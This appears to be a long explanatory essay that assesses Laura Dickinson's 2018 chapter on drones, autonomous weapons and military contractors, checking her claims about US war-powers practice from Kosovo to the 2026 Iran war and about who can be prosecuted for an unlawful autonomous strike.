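# Laura A. Dickinson on Drones, Automated Weapons and Private Military Contractors

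## Who operates a drone, and what Dickinson argues

Laura A. Dickinson is a law professor at George Washington University. She writes about the law of armed conflict and about contractors, the private companies and their employees that governments hire for military, security and intelligence work. She published the book *Outsourcing War and Peace* in 2011. According to her George Washington University Law School profile, *Laura A. Dickinson*, she has also worked for the government she writes about, as special counsel to the Defense Department's general counsel in 2016–17 and as a senior policy adviser at the State Department. She has proposed reforms since 2006, most recently in a 2026 article.

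In *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, a 2018 book chapter, Dickinson examines two changes in how the United States fights: the spread of drones (uncrewed aircraft that people fly remotely) and weapons that can find and hit a target partly on their own, and the hiring of contractors. Scholars had written at length about each change, but Dickinson argues that the two strain the law of war more together than separately, making the whole problem "worse than the sum of its parts". Part of her reason is practical: drones need a large ground staff, and contractors supply much of it, so each trend encourages the other.

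Dickinson raises two legal concerns, the first about how Congress and the president share war powers. Under the US Constitution, Congress declares war and the president commands the armed forces. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute, limits "hostilities" without congressional approval to about sixty days. Drones and contractors both keep down the official count of American casualties. Dickinson argues that this makes it politically easier for a president to act without Congress and lets government lawyers argue that the operation is too small to need approval. Her second concern is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and relies on punishing individuals for war crimes. She uses the term "fragmentation" for the problem that so many people, in and out of uniform, contribute to a strike that a prosecutor may find no one who clearly decided on it.

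Both arguments depend on a factual picture of who does what, and a single patrol is enough to draw it.

### A 24-hour patrol

General Atomics' Predator and Reaper were the core of the armed American drone fleet when Dickinson wrote. The U.S. Air Force flies them in "combat air patrols". When it was flying sixty a day, it described a patrol as essentially having an aircraft in the air, so that commanders have surveillance at all times and weapons when they want them. It said that people from more than thirty career fields supported each patrol.

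General Atomics often stays involved after selling a drone, since manufacturers also sell maintenance and logistics. In *Drone Contractors*, a post from about mid-2015 on the national security law site Just Security, Dickinson cited a 2012 estimate that contractors filled 75 to 100 percent of the maintenance jobs for some categories of drone. Contractors have also reportedly fuelled drones and loaded munitions onto them at overseas bases. Some of this work was for the CIA, which had its own drone programme. In one reported case, a bomb assembled by the firm formerly called Blackwater fell off the aircraft short of its target, which led to a search for the unexploded weapon.

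A small crew near the runway handles a drone's takeoff and landing. For the rest of the flight, pilots and sensor operators at a distant control centre fly it over a satellite link, in constant contact with commanders, analysts and lawyers, according to The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015). Contractors have helped fly drones from the start. General Atomics supplied some of the pilots for the Predator's first sorties, according to the defence writer Richard Whittle, cited in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015). By the time of the chapter, the Air Force allowed contractors to help with takeoff and landing but not to "pilot" a drone during the targeting part of its mission. Contractors also flew smaller surveillance drones such as the ScanEagle and the Raven, whose pictures can feed later decisions about targets. A shortage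 of military pilots, which grew worse with the campaign against the Islamic State, was pushing the Air Force to hire more contractors.

By 2010 the average drone patrol needed ten pilots and thirty video analysts, according to a presentation by David Deptula, the general who oversaw the growth of Air Force surveillance. The Bureau concluded that one analyst in eight was a contractor, which would be about four in a team of thirty. Dickinson cited the Bureau's figure soon afterwards in Just Security's *Drones and Contractor Mission Creep*.

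Dickinson writes that contractors perform "virtually the entire array of tasks" in drone operations. This is a fair description of the range of their work, except that officially they do not fly armed aircraft during the search for targets or choose what to strike. It needs some care as a description of how much of the workforce they make up. Contractors do most of the maintenance on some aircraft, but they are a small minority of the people working at the video screens, whose work matters most for her argument.

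### When analysis shades into targeting

US procurement law forbids the government to outsource "inherently governmental functions", and Lawfare's *Contractors in the “Kill Chain”?* applies this ban to contractor support that amounts to direct participation in hostilities. The military has said that drone contractors may not select targets. Dickinson doubts that this rule can hold in practice because of the contractors' experience. Contractor analysts are almost all former military people, and they stay in the job while their uniformed colleagues move from post to post. One analyst is quoted in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015) as saying that an experienced contractor often acts as a "right-hand man" to the officers in charge, who "lean on those people" to make better decisions. The officer still gives the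 order but relies on the contractor's account of what is on the screen, so contractors can influence the decision without anyone breaking a rule.

In the *Mission Creep* post, Dickinson compares drone operations to a 2004 incident in Najaf, where a crowd massed around a building of the occupation authority in Iraq that armed contractors were guarding. A 25-year-old marine corporal, who was there to install communications equipment and was perhaps the only American soldier on the site, seemed to ask the contractors what to do. Accounts differ, and Dickinson argues that it is hard to tell who was supervising whom.

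In 2010, a US air strike on a convoy in Oruzgan province, Afghanistan, killed at least fifteen civilians. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reported that the Army general who investigated was surprised to learn that a contractor had played a central role. She had overseen the analysts watching a Predator drone's video of the convoy from a base in Florida. The newspaper wrote that an Army captain ordered the strike "based partly on her analysis", while Dickinson writes in her *Drone Contractors* post that the decision rested "largely" on it. Whether such analysis counts as targeting mostly depends on how much the decision relied on it, and outsiders have little evidence to settle that.

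People inside the Air Force also disagreed about the danger. Keric Clanahan, an Air Force officer, divided the "kill chain" into six steps: find the target, map its location, track it, aim a laser at it, fire, and assess the damage. He argued that the closer a job comes to that chain, the stronger the case for keeping contractors out of it, and he wanted only military personnel as pilots and sensor operators. Deptula, by then retired, told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that he saw no danger of contractors crossing into a combatant's role, and put weapons deployment at less than 2 percent. His response addresses the worry that contractors might fire missiles but does little to address Dickinson's, since finding and tracking come before firing, and in Oruzgan the contractor's contribution was over before anyone fired.

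### How many people, and how many contractors

The chapter is inconsistent about crew size. Early on, Dickinson writes that each Predator or Reaper patrol "requires at least 350 people", but two pages later she writes that it "could require up to 350". Both can be right only if the number is exactly 350, and neither sentence has a footnote.

Other counts from those years are much lower. The Air Force put the number at about 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, according to a news report that Truthout reprinted. An undated item in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Apples and Oranges*, gives about 170 for either aircraft. The entries in The Guardian's chart add up to 212. Dickinson had written "approximately 160 to 180" in the *Drone Contractors* post, about three years before the chapter came out. The 350 falls within the 300 to 500 she gives for the Global Hawk, a bigger surveillance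 drone, so she may have mixed up the two aircraft, but that is a guess. An Air Force spokesman gave a lower figure for the Global Hawk, around 260. Without a source for the 350, it is better to use a figure between 160 and a little over 210.

The correction does little to weaken her argument, because most of the people who staff an "unmanned" aircraft don't operate the controls, whichever total is used. Of the 212 people in the Guardian's chart, 28 are pilots or sensor operators and 77 work in maintenance.

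The chapter's main figure for contracting as a whole is better sourced. Citing the 2011 final report of the Commission on Wartime Contracting, Dickinson writes that the US government employed more than 260,000 contractors at the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, at times more than the number of American troops there. These contractors built bases, cooked, cut soldiers' hair, maintained weapons, guarded diplomats and interrogated detainees. Few of those jobs involve drones, so the figure shows how readily the government hires contractors but not how large a part they play in a strike. By July 2015 the Defense Department had 41,900 contractors in the area of Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Afghanistan. That count excludes the State Department's contractors, whose number the department did not publish.

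### What counts as autonomous

Dickinson notes that most drones are not autonomous weapons, because people fly them by remote control. Which weapons count as autonomous depends on the definition, and she quotes several.

Dickinson's main definition comes from a 2011 report of the International Committee of the Red Cross. It describes a weapon that works in a "self-contained and independent manner" once a person has deployed it, and that can detect a particular type of target and then fire. She adds, from the same page of the report, that an autonomous system can "learn or adapt" as its surroundings change. These seem to describe two different kinds of system. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu noted in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* (2012) that the report separated remote-controlled, automated and autonomous systems. A machine that fires at a preset type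 of object fits the automated category better than the autonomous one.

In a footnote, Dickinson gives alternative definitions of autonomy in weapons. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch classifies weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" (must give the command to fire), "on the loop" (can override the machine) or "out of the loop" (can do neither). The Red Cross has since adopted nearly the same wording as the Pentagon. Its position paper (ICRC 2026) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks one or more targets without further human action. The ICRC is concerned that the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where, because the surroundings trigger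 the strike by matching a general target profile.

The choice of definition affects whether Dickinson is right that no fully autonomous weapons are in operation and that they may be decades away. Her claim is plausible if autonomy means learning or something like independent judgement. Under the 2012 and 2026 wording, it is doubtful even for the systems she lists, including Israel's Harpy, which seeks out enemy radar and dives into it. Her summaries also tend to blur the categories. For example, she writes of "autonomous weapons" reducing the casualty count, but nearly all her evidence concerns aircraft flown remotely by human pilots.

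The partially autonomous systems in the chapter are mostly defensive. They sit in a fixed place and detect and destroy incoming rockets or shells, leaving the operator at most a moment to accept, reject or override the machine's next action. More than thirty countries use them. Phalanx protects US Navy ships from missiles, and Raytheon won a $115.5 million contract in 2014 to overhaul and upgrade it. C-RAM is the Army's land version, used against rockets, artillery and mortars. Northrop Grumman installed and maintained it at forward bases in Afghanistan and Iraq, and held a $122 million contract for engineering, production, deployment and logistics. Dickinson adds that Raytheon also supports C-RAM, but the press release in her footnote is about Patriot, a different air defence system. Mixed teams of Northrop Grumman employees and Navy personnel tested the X-47B, a drone that can take off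 and land by itself, flying alongside crewed aircraft.

In these examples, contractors build, install, test, repair and upgrade the weapons. Dickinson says they may also operate such weapons on the battlefield, but none of her cases involves a contractor operating an active Phalanx or C-RAM. Her evidence that contractors take part in operations is much stronger for drones.

### Earlier work on the same ground

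Dickinson writes that "few, if any" scholars had dealt with the combined force of these weapons and privatization. "Few" is defensible, but some scholars had dealt with it, including one in her own footnotes.

Clanahan published "Drone-Sourcing?" in 2012 in the Federal Circuit Bar Journal, which a HuffPost column identifies as a journal of George Washington University, Dickinson's institution. Dickinson cites the article on contractors steering drones. According to the summary in sUAS News' *Drones* (2012), it describes the tasks that contractors perform in the Air Force's drone programme and discusses whether the Air Force should entrust those tasks to them. The article thus addresses drones and contractors together, though its question is about what the government may outsource.

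Liu's article of the same year comes closer. Under the heading "the civilianization of military force", Liu writes that civilians are deeply involved in maintaining and using autonomous and remote weapons, citing the same Los Angeles Times report that Dickinson later used. Liu draws consequences that Dickinson does not pursue. A factory that makes such weapons alongside civilian goods may become a lawful target, and civilians who operate them probably lose their protection from attack while they do so and risk prosecution at home. Liu also warns that no one may answer for what these weapons do, and compares this danger to the earlier allegations of impunity against private military companies. Liu mentions in passing the claim that fewer casualties would remove democratic resistance to sending forces abroad.

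So most parts of the argument had already been made by 2012. But Liu treats the civilians mainly as people whom an enemy might lawfully attack, and attributes the gap in responsibility to the machines and the networks that link them. Dickinson adds that contractors widen that same gap because they often stand outside the chain of command, and she connects the low casualty count with specific legal opinions on when a president needs approval from Congress.

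## Kosovo, Libya and the Islamic State: using force without Congress

Dickinson's argument draws on legal opinions about two questions, one constitutional and one statutory. Congress has the power to declare war and controls military spending, but it has not formally declared war since 1942, and presidents have often used force without asking it first. Government lawyers defend this practice by arguing that many operations are too small to be a "war" in the constitutional sense. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch on the law, applied its test for such operations in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011). The office asks whether an operation serves an important national interest and whether its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war. Generally, only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" qualify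 as war, typically those that expose US military personnel to significant risk over a substantial period.

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed after the Vietnam War, requires a president who sends US forces into "hostilities" to report to Congress within 48 hours. A sixty-day limit on the operation then starts to run, and it can stretch to ninety days if military necessity requires. Congress can lift the limit by declaring war or authorizing the operation, or it can extend the deadline. The statute does not define "hostilities". An operation can be too small to be a war and still count as hostilities, so a president who wants to continue past day sixty without Congress's approval needs more than the argument that the operation is not a war.

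### How drones and contractors enter the argument

Drones and contractors do work that soldiers and aircrew would otherwise do, so fewer people in uniform are in danger. The official casualty count also falls, since a lost drone has no crew on board. Dickinson notes in *Privatization and the National Security Constitution* (2026) that the Department of Labor counts contractor deaths separately and that news reports on casualties rarely include them. She argues that a war meets less opposition when few Americans seem to be dying in it, so a president risks less by acting alone and Congress has less reason to step in. In her account, the low risk also supports a legal argument for acting alone, because government lawyers consider the danger to US forces when they decide whether an operation is a war or involves hostilities.

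In the 2018 chapter, Dickinson treats drones and contractors as a pair. In the 2026 article, a review of legal scholar Harold Koh's book on presidential power, she describes a separate legal role for contractors. Contractors "are not technically U.S. armed forces", so moving a dangerous job from a soldier to a contractor reduces the risk that the Office of Legal Counsel measures, even if the job is just as dangerous.

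Dickinson credits part of this to Jon Michaels, who argued in a 2004 article and a 2017 book, *Constitutional Coup*, that privatization makes war politically easier and weakens Congress's incentive to use its powers. She adds drones to the argument and ties it to particular legal opinions. That tie is easiest to check against the three campaigns in her chapter.

### Kosovo, 1999

On 24 March 1999 President Bill Clinton and NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. The deaths of American soldiers in Somalia in 1993 were still a fresh memory, and Clinton relied on air power to avoid more. The campaign lasted 78 days. US aircraft flew 23,208 of about 37,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), and the United States had no combat casualties. Estimates of Yugoslav civilian casualties range from 480 to 530.

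The US military used three kinds of drone, the Predator, the Hunter and the Pioneer. They sent back live video that helped commanders choose targets, but none fired a weapon. Contractors supplied linguists and intelligence support, moved fuel inland from the Adriatic and built three refugee camps. Many more contractors arrived after the bombing to do construction, logistics, training and policing alongside the peacekeepers. Across the Balkans there were roughly 1.5 contractors for every American soldier, and Dickinson argues that this allowed the United States to send only 7,000 troops.

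Congress never settled on a position. A resolution authorizing the air strikes failed in the House on a 213–213 tie. The House also voted 427–2 against declaring war, rejected a demand for withdrawal by a large majority, and voted 249–180 to block money for ground troops. Congress then passed an emergency spending bill with $12.9 billion for the campaign.

That money became the legal justification for continuing past day sixty. In a 2000 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it, although a section of the War Powers Resolution appears to rule out treating funding as authorization. The argument does not depend on casualties. Dickinson finds a casualty argument for Kosovo in the office's 2011 Libya opinion, but she does so by reading a sentence about avoiding "the difficulties of withdrawal and risks of escalation" as a description of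 the Kosovo campaign, when it describes the operations planned for Libya. The office did compare the two campaigns, but the similarity it cited was that both used air strikes without ground troops.

Dickinson also says the American casualty figures for Kosovo were low mainly because the official count left out losses of drones and contractors. She gives no figure for contractors killed or injured there, so the chapter doesn't support the claim. A simpler explanation is that the United States fought no ground war and its pilots survived, although American commanders later told the Senate that Yugoslav forces had fired more than 700 missiles at NATO aircraft.

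Her point about the peacekeepers is stronger politically than legally. Contractors may have made it easier to win public support for the Kosovo mission, but the president's lawyers could probably have defended it without them. If soldiers had done all the contractors' work, the force would have grown from 7,000 to roughly 17,500, assuming that the ratio of 1.5 contractors per soldier for the whole of the Balkans also held in Kosovo. The Office of Legal Counsel had already concluded that sending up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994, and about 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995, would not be a war, although it called the Bosnian deployment "more problematic" than air or naval operations.

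### Libya, 2011: the constitutional opinion

President Barack Obama joined a coalition air campaign against Muammar Qadhafi's forces in Libya on 19 March 2011. This time the UN Security Council had approved the use of force to protect civilians. By the end of the month the United States had handed command to NATO.

The Office of Legal Counsel dated its opinion 1 April, recording advice it had given before the first strikes. It found two sufficient national interests, stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the Security Council. It then concluded that the operation would not be a war, because the United States did not aim to conquer or occupy territory and would carry out air strikes and support missions without ground troops. The office reasoned that the absence of ground troops made withdrawal easier and escalation less likely. It also noted that the risk of substantial American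 casualties was low.

Dickinson writes that drones and contractors made this low risk possible, but the dates don't fit that account well. About three weeks after the opinion, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that Obama had approved armed Predators, according to Pellerin's *Gates: Obama OKs Predator Strikes in Libya* (2011). Until then the Predators over Libya had only done surveillance. The first armed flights were cancelled because of bad weather, and Obama's letter to Congress, published by the White House (2011), dates the drone strikes from 23 April. The legal opinion mentions neither drones nor contractors. Its precedents include the bombing of Bosnia in 1995 and of Yugoslavia in 1999, both of which put American pilots at risk. The office relied much more on the absence of ground troops than on the absence of pilots.

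The evidence about contractors dates from even later. Dickinson describes guards whom the US embassy hired after the air campaign, and two CIA contractors, Tyrone Woods and Glen Doherty, whom militants killed in Benghazi in September 2012. She says the contractor presence was "smaller and quieter" than elsewhere because the new Libyan government was wary of it. But in the 2026 article she cites this chapter for the claim that "a large number of contractors" supported the operations in both Kosovo and Libya. The chapter does not support that claim for Libya. Contractors probably helped maintain the Predators and analyse their video there, as they did elsewhere, but she gives no numbers.

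Dickinson could still be right even though the opinion does not mention contractors. If contractors reduce the number of soldiers at risk, a lawyer can cite the lower number without explaining it. But she then needs other evidence that soldiers would have done the work if contractors had not, and that this would have changed the legal answer. The chapter comes closest to providing such evidence for the peacekeepers in Kosovo and has nothing comparable for the Libyan air campaign.

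### Libya, 2011: "hostilities"

The sixtieth day fell on 20 May, while American strikes continued. On 3 June the House rejected, by 265 to 148, a resolution ordering withdrawal within fifteen days. It passed another, by 268 to 145, which criticized Obama for failing to give "a compelling rationale" and asked for one within fourteen days. On 24 June it voted against authorizing the operation (123–295) and against limiting its funding to certain activities (180–238). A Senate resolution sponsored by John Kerry and John McCain would have authorized the operation but forbidden ground troops. According to a footnote in Dickinson's chapter, it would also have forbidden security contractors, which suggests that some senators had already thought of contractors as a way around a ban on troops. The sponsors withdrew it without a vote.

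Other administration lawyers now argued, over the objections of the Office of Legal Counsel, that the sixty-day limit did not apply because the strikes were not "hostilities". The White House defended this position in a report of 15 June, saying that US forces were supporting a multinational coalition and that there was no sustained fighting, no exchange of fire with hostile forces, no ground presence, no serious threat of US casualties and little chance of escalation. The legal passage mentions neither drones nor contractors. Slate (2011) connected the argument to drones that month, pointing out that Libyan troops could not exchange fire with a drone at 15,000 feet or kill a pilot who was not on board.

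Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended the position before the Senate in *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He argued that four features together kept the operation outside the sixty-day rule: a limited mission, limited exposure of US forces, a limited risk of escalation and limited military means. He listed Predator strikes "against discrete targets" under limited means and did not mention contractors. He added that the conclusion might have been different if any one of the four features had been missing.

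Much of the defence relies on history. Congress deliberately left "hostilities" undefined in 1973. Two years later, government lawyers told Congress they understood the term to mean units of the US armed forces "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. Koh argued that the Congress of 1973 worried mainly about the safety of American forces and about being dragged into another Vietnam, both of little concern in Libya. Several congressional leaders had agreed with the administration, including the Republican speaker, John Boehner, who said on 1 June that it had met the statute's requirements. Koh also contrasted Libya with Kosovo, where NATO had flown more than 14,000 strike sorties and US forces had delivered over 23,000 weapons. By that reasoning, the Kosovo campaign might well have counted as hostilities, even though it produced no American combat casualties.

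One objection comes from the drafting of the statute. A House committee chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it considered the word "somewhat broader". Yet in *Questions for the Record* (2011), Koh told Senator Richard Lugar that US forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for purposes of international law. If "hostilities" is the broader term, it is odd that forces could be in an armed conflict but not in hostilities. Koh answered that the committee had not clearly said what either term meant. In *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR* (2011), the law professor Robert Chesney thought that Koh was struggling on this point.

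Drones helped the administration here, although they had not helped the earlier constitutional opinion. But Dickinson goes too far when she says that crewed planes had quickly moved into "a mere supporting role" while drones carried out the strikes. Equipo Nizkor's *Strikes in Libya Followed Handoff to NATO* reports that, about a week after the White House report, military officials said American warplanes had struck about 60 times since the handover to NATO and drones about 30. Crewed planes were therefore still carrying out most of the American strikes when lawyers were making the argument. Drones caught up later, launching 145 strikes over the whole campaign, almost half of the American total.

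The argument is also older than armed drones. Koh pointed out that the Reagan administration had denied that US forces were in hostilities in Lebanon, where attacks killed four marines, and had not acknowledged hostilities in Grenada, where nearly twenty Americans died. Since lawyers took that position even when Americans were dying, drones can hardly have created it, though they made it easier to believe.

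According to Dickinson's summary of Koh's 2024 book, Koh still considers the Libya position justified but now accepts that it reflects too broad a view of presidential war powers. He proposes that Congress define both "hostilities" and "armed forces". A definition of "armed forces" could settle whether the term includes contractors.

### The Islamic State, from 2014

The air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria began in August 2014. By June 2015 the United States and its partners had carried out more than 3,700 strikes, using aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. Drones carried out about 15 percent of the strikes, according to US Central Command. Dickinson says that drones played "an even more significant part" than in Libya. Drones carried out almost half the strikes in Libya, so she is wrong about their share, but she is probably right in absolute terms, since 15 percent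 of 3,700 is about 555. Drones also did much of the surveillance over cities, with contractors in their usual supporting jobs. Obama meanwhile promised no "enduring offensive ground combat operations".

The Obama administration's legal justification for the campaign against the Islamic State was that Congress had already authorized it, through the 2001 authorization against al-Qaeda and the Taliban and the 2002 authorization for the war in Iraq. Dickinson calls the link between al-Qaeda and the Islamic State "tenuous", since the two groups were fighting each other in Syria. Obama asked Congress for a new authorization in February 2015, but it stalled, and she thinks members were content to avoid the vote.

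Low casualties may have made it easier for Congress to do nothing about this campaign, but they were not the legal basis for acting without Congress. Dickinson warns that a future administration could use the Libya precedent to argue that a similar campaign needs no authorization, because contractors and autonomous weapons keep the risk to troops low. She doubts that Obama's lawyers would have gone that far.

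### The boat strikes, 2025

Her prediction nearly came true under a later administration. In early September 2025 the United States began killing people on boats that it said were smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. The first strike killed eleven people, according to Common Dreams. President Donald Trump notified Congress on 4 September, so the sixtieth day was 3 November.

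A few days before that, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities and could continue, as Lyngaas reported in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes*. In 2011 that office had objected to the equivalent argument about Libya. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, a senior official said the military was making the strikes "largely by unmanned aerial vehicles", launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. The official added that, even at its broadest, the War Powers Resolution applies to placing US servicemembers in harm's way.

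This is almost exactly the drone half of Dickinson's argument, stated more openly than Obama's lawyers stated it. It also omits most of the factors Koh relied on. There was no NATO command and no Security Council resolution to limit the mission, and the Daily Herald reported signs that Trump might extend the campaign to targets inside Venezuela. Koh's conclusion could have changed if one factor were missing, but the official's argument rests on little more than distance and would exempt almost any campaign against people who cannot shoot back.

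The argument that there was an armed conflict but no hostilities also returned. A secret memo from the same office argued that the strikes were lawful because the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, according to a New York Times report that Goddard quotes in *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims* (2025). The reported reasoning does not involve contractors.

In November 2025 George Washington University offered Dickinson to reporters as an expert on the legality of the strikes (*Media Tip Sheet*, 2025). Her 2026 article discusses neither the strikes nor the war with Iran that followed.

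### The war with Iran, 2026

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which put the sixty-day deadline on 1 May. The administration relied on a ceasefire that Trump had ordered on 7 April, and did not claim that the war was too small to count as hostilities, which would have been implausible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that during a ceasefire "the 60-day clock pauses or stops", according to OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026). On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated".

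Democrats replied that the continuing naval blockade of Iran was itself a form of hostilities, Axios reported in *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). NOTUS (2026) noted that the letter did not say US forces were leaving the region. Some Republicans were drafting an authorization, but Congress did not try to enforce the deadline, according to PBS (2026). Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the process was not constitutional. The Obama administration had not gone that far. In 2011 Koh endorsed a 1980 Office of Legal Counsel opinion that accepted Congress's general power to set such a limit, as Chesney highlighted in *Koh on the Constitutionality of WPR 60-Day Clock* (2011).

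The Iran war does not fit well with any account that gives drones and contractors the main role in Congress's retreat. The administration itself had described the war as hostilities, yet the president continued it past the deadline and Congress let him. Dickinson partly allows for this, because she traces Congress's retreat to the Korean War and says that the new ways of fighting have "arguably" taken it to another level. On 7 May, six days after the deadline, the United States bombed Iran's Qeshm port and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios, in *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026), that this did not restart the war.

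## A Harpy strike that kills civilians: who is criminally responsible

Dickinson uses the Israeli Harpy to illustrate her second concern, that it is hard to find anyone to prosecute after an unlawful strike. A person launches this radar-hunting weapon, but nobody chooses which radar it hits. She imagines a Harpy strike that kills many civilians and arguably violates the rule of proportionality, and asks who should be held criminally responsible for the deaths.

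Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A high death toll doesn't prove a violation, because the rule concerns what people expected before the attack. The person who launches a Harpy may not know which radar it will find or who lives near that radar.

Dickinson lists six candidates for criminal responsibility: the person who could have overridden the weapon, the commander of the area, the officials who set the policy for using it, the people who wrote its targeting criteria, the engineers, and anyone whose intelligence helped determine the target. She doesn't work through the case against each, but the rules she describes allow it.

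### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Most war crimes require the accused to have acted "willfully". Dickinson, following the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, takes this to mean intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Some courts may require more than recklessness. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), cites a 2008 decision of the International Criminal Court for the view that unlawful attacks require direct intent, which would leave a reckless launch unpunished.

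To convict the overseer, a prosecutor would have to show that the overseer had a real chance to stop the Harpy, realized that it was likely to kill civilians unlawfully, and let it continue. That is hard to prove if the overseer had only a few seconds, and the charge fails if nobody could recall the weapon. The commander is at greater risk of conviction, since ordering the launch despite knowing that the radars in the area stood among homes may have been reckless. The policy-makers are further from the strike, and a prosecutor would need evidence that they knew their policy would lead to unlawful attacks or consciously ignored that risk.

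Whoever wrote the targeting criteria could be guilty if they knew that the criteria also matched, for example, a civilian airport's radar. An engineer who deliberately programmed the weapon to hit civilians would be one of Crootof's "easy cases", but an honest design mistake is not a crime. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the engineer's work caused the deaths, although years and many other people's decisions may separate the two. Bo adds that tracing the cause may be impossible if the system relies on opaque machine learning. Someone who supplied intelligence could be guilty only if they lied or passed on a report they knew was dangerously unreliable.

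On the right facts, then, a court could convict any of the six, and Dickinson accepts that some of them might plausibly stand trial. She is troubled by the case that Crootof calls hard, in which nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof would rather have states pay for such harm under a civil law of "war torts" than make negligence a crime. In a passage that Drake quotes in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), she warned that criminalizing negligence would turn every commander into a war criminal.

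Dickinson reports that the American and British governments say the last human to make a decision about the weapon's operation should be responsible. She calls this arguably inadequate because no single person makes the decision to strike. The rule could also punish the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents that found pilots continued to take the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

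### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. The superior need not have wanted the crime, but someone must have committed one. If a soldier murders prisoners, for example, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish the murder. Heather Roff, whom Dickinson also cites, points out that this doctrine and related ones, such as aiding and abetting, assume that at least one person had a guilty mind. A Harpy has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for which its commander would be liable under this doctrine.

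The legal scholar Jens Ohlin thinks the doctrine can still apply. He traces it to the Nuremberg trials, where commanders did harm through a bureaucracy, and argues that their control over it matters more than a subordinate's intent. He compares an autonomous weapon to such a bureaucracy, and its choice among targets to an official's discretion. On his view, commanders could be guilty if they controlled the weapon and should have known what it would do.

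Dickinson replies that control over an office full of people does not translate easily into control over a complicated machine. She adds that Ohlin himself requires at least recklessness, and that in many cases nobody will have been reckless. In a separate chapter, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), she supports this with two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, taken from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. A US Patriot air defence battery mistook a British aircraft for a missile, the operator accepted the identification, and the aircraft's crew died. Later, another Patriot battery detected a missile that did not exist. Its operators made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it shot down an American F-18.

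These accidents show that operators can lose control of a weapon without noticing. They are a weaker answer to Ohlin when commanders already know of the danger, because using a weapon they know they cannot control may itself be reckless. His argument therefore gets stronger as a military learns how its weapons fail. According to Drake, the Army restricted the Patriot's automatic mode after the first accident, but only for one class of missile. The second accident happened less than two weeks later, in the mode the order had not restricted.

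### Adding a contractor

Dickinson names no contractor in the Harpy example, but adding one tests the other half of her argument. Suppose a contractor's analyst studied drone video and reported that nobody lived near the radar. Working for a private company gives the analyst no immunity, because courts have been able to prosecute civilians for war crimes since Nuremberg. If the analyst knew that the report was false and that people would die, the prosecutor could charge the analyst.

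The official who used the report is harder to hold criminally responsible. Under command responsibility, the prosecutor must show that the official had effective control over the analyst, and contractors often work outside the chain of command. Dickinson thinks general supervision of a large contract would probably not be enough. But international courts also accept control in practice, without formal authority, so an officer who directed the analyst's work every day might still meet the test.

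### Why she turns to Nuremberg

Thousands of people had helped to commit the crimes tried at Nuremberg, so prosecutors charged 22 individuals and six organizations, including the SS, the Gestapo and the Reich Cabinet. If the tribunal declared an organization criminal, later courts could convict people for having belonged to it.

The judges declared only three of the six groups criminal, and they limited the effect of such a declaration. A group had to have a common purpose and a connection with the crimes. Members who did not know of its criminal purpose, or whom the state had drafted into it, were exempt unless they had personally taken part in the crimes. Later courts still had to examine what each member knew.

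Even this limited version would not help with the Harpy, because the analyst, the engineer and the commander share a lawful purpose, destroying a radar. Later tribunals used the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, which covers people who take part in a common criminal plan. Drake notes that it is nicknamed "Just Convict Everyone". Allison Danner and Jenny Martinez warned that such doctrines can turn into guilt by association. Dickinson agrees that their concern makes sense under traditional criminal law, but says that following it may leave many acts inside bureaucracies unpunished.

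Dickinson takes the moral side of the problem from David Luban, who wrote about responsibility in bureaucracies. Luban argued that Nazi officials could think of themselves as cogs in a machine, but that any ignorance was wilful because they had avoided finding out. A harder case would be a bureaucracy in which everyone is truly ignorant. Dickinson thinks automation and contracting may produce one, since each contractor handles one part of a drone's construction, maintenance or operation and may not know its larger purpose. This is hard to believe of people who load bombs or watch video for targets. It is more plausible that they don't know a particular strike will be unlawful, and a prosecutor would need to prove that they did.

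### Is the whole worse than the sum of its parts?

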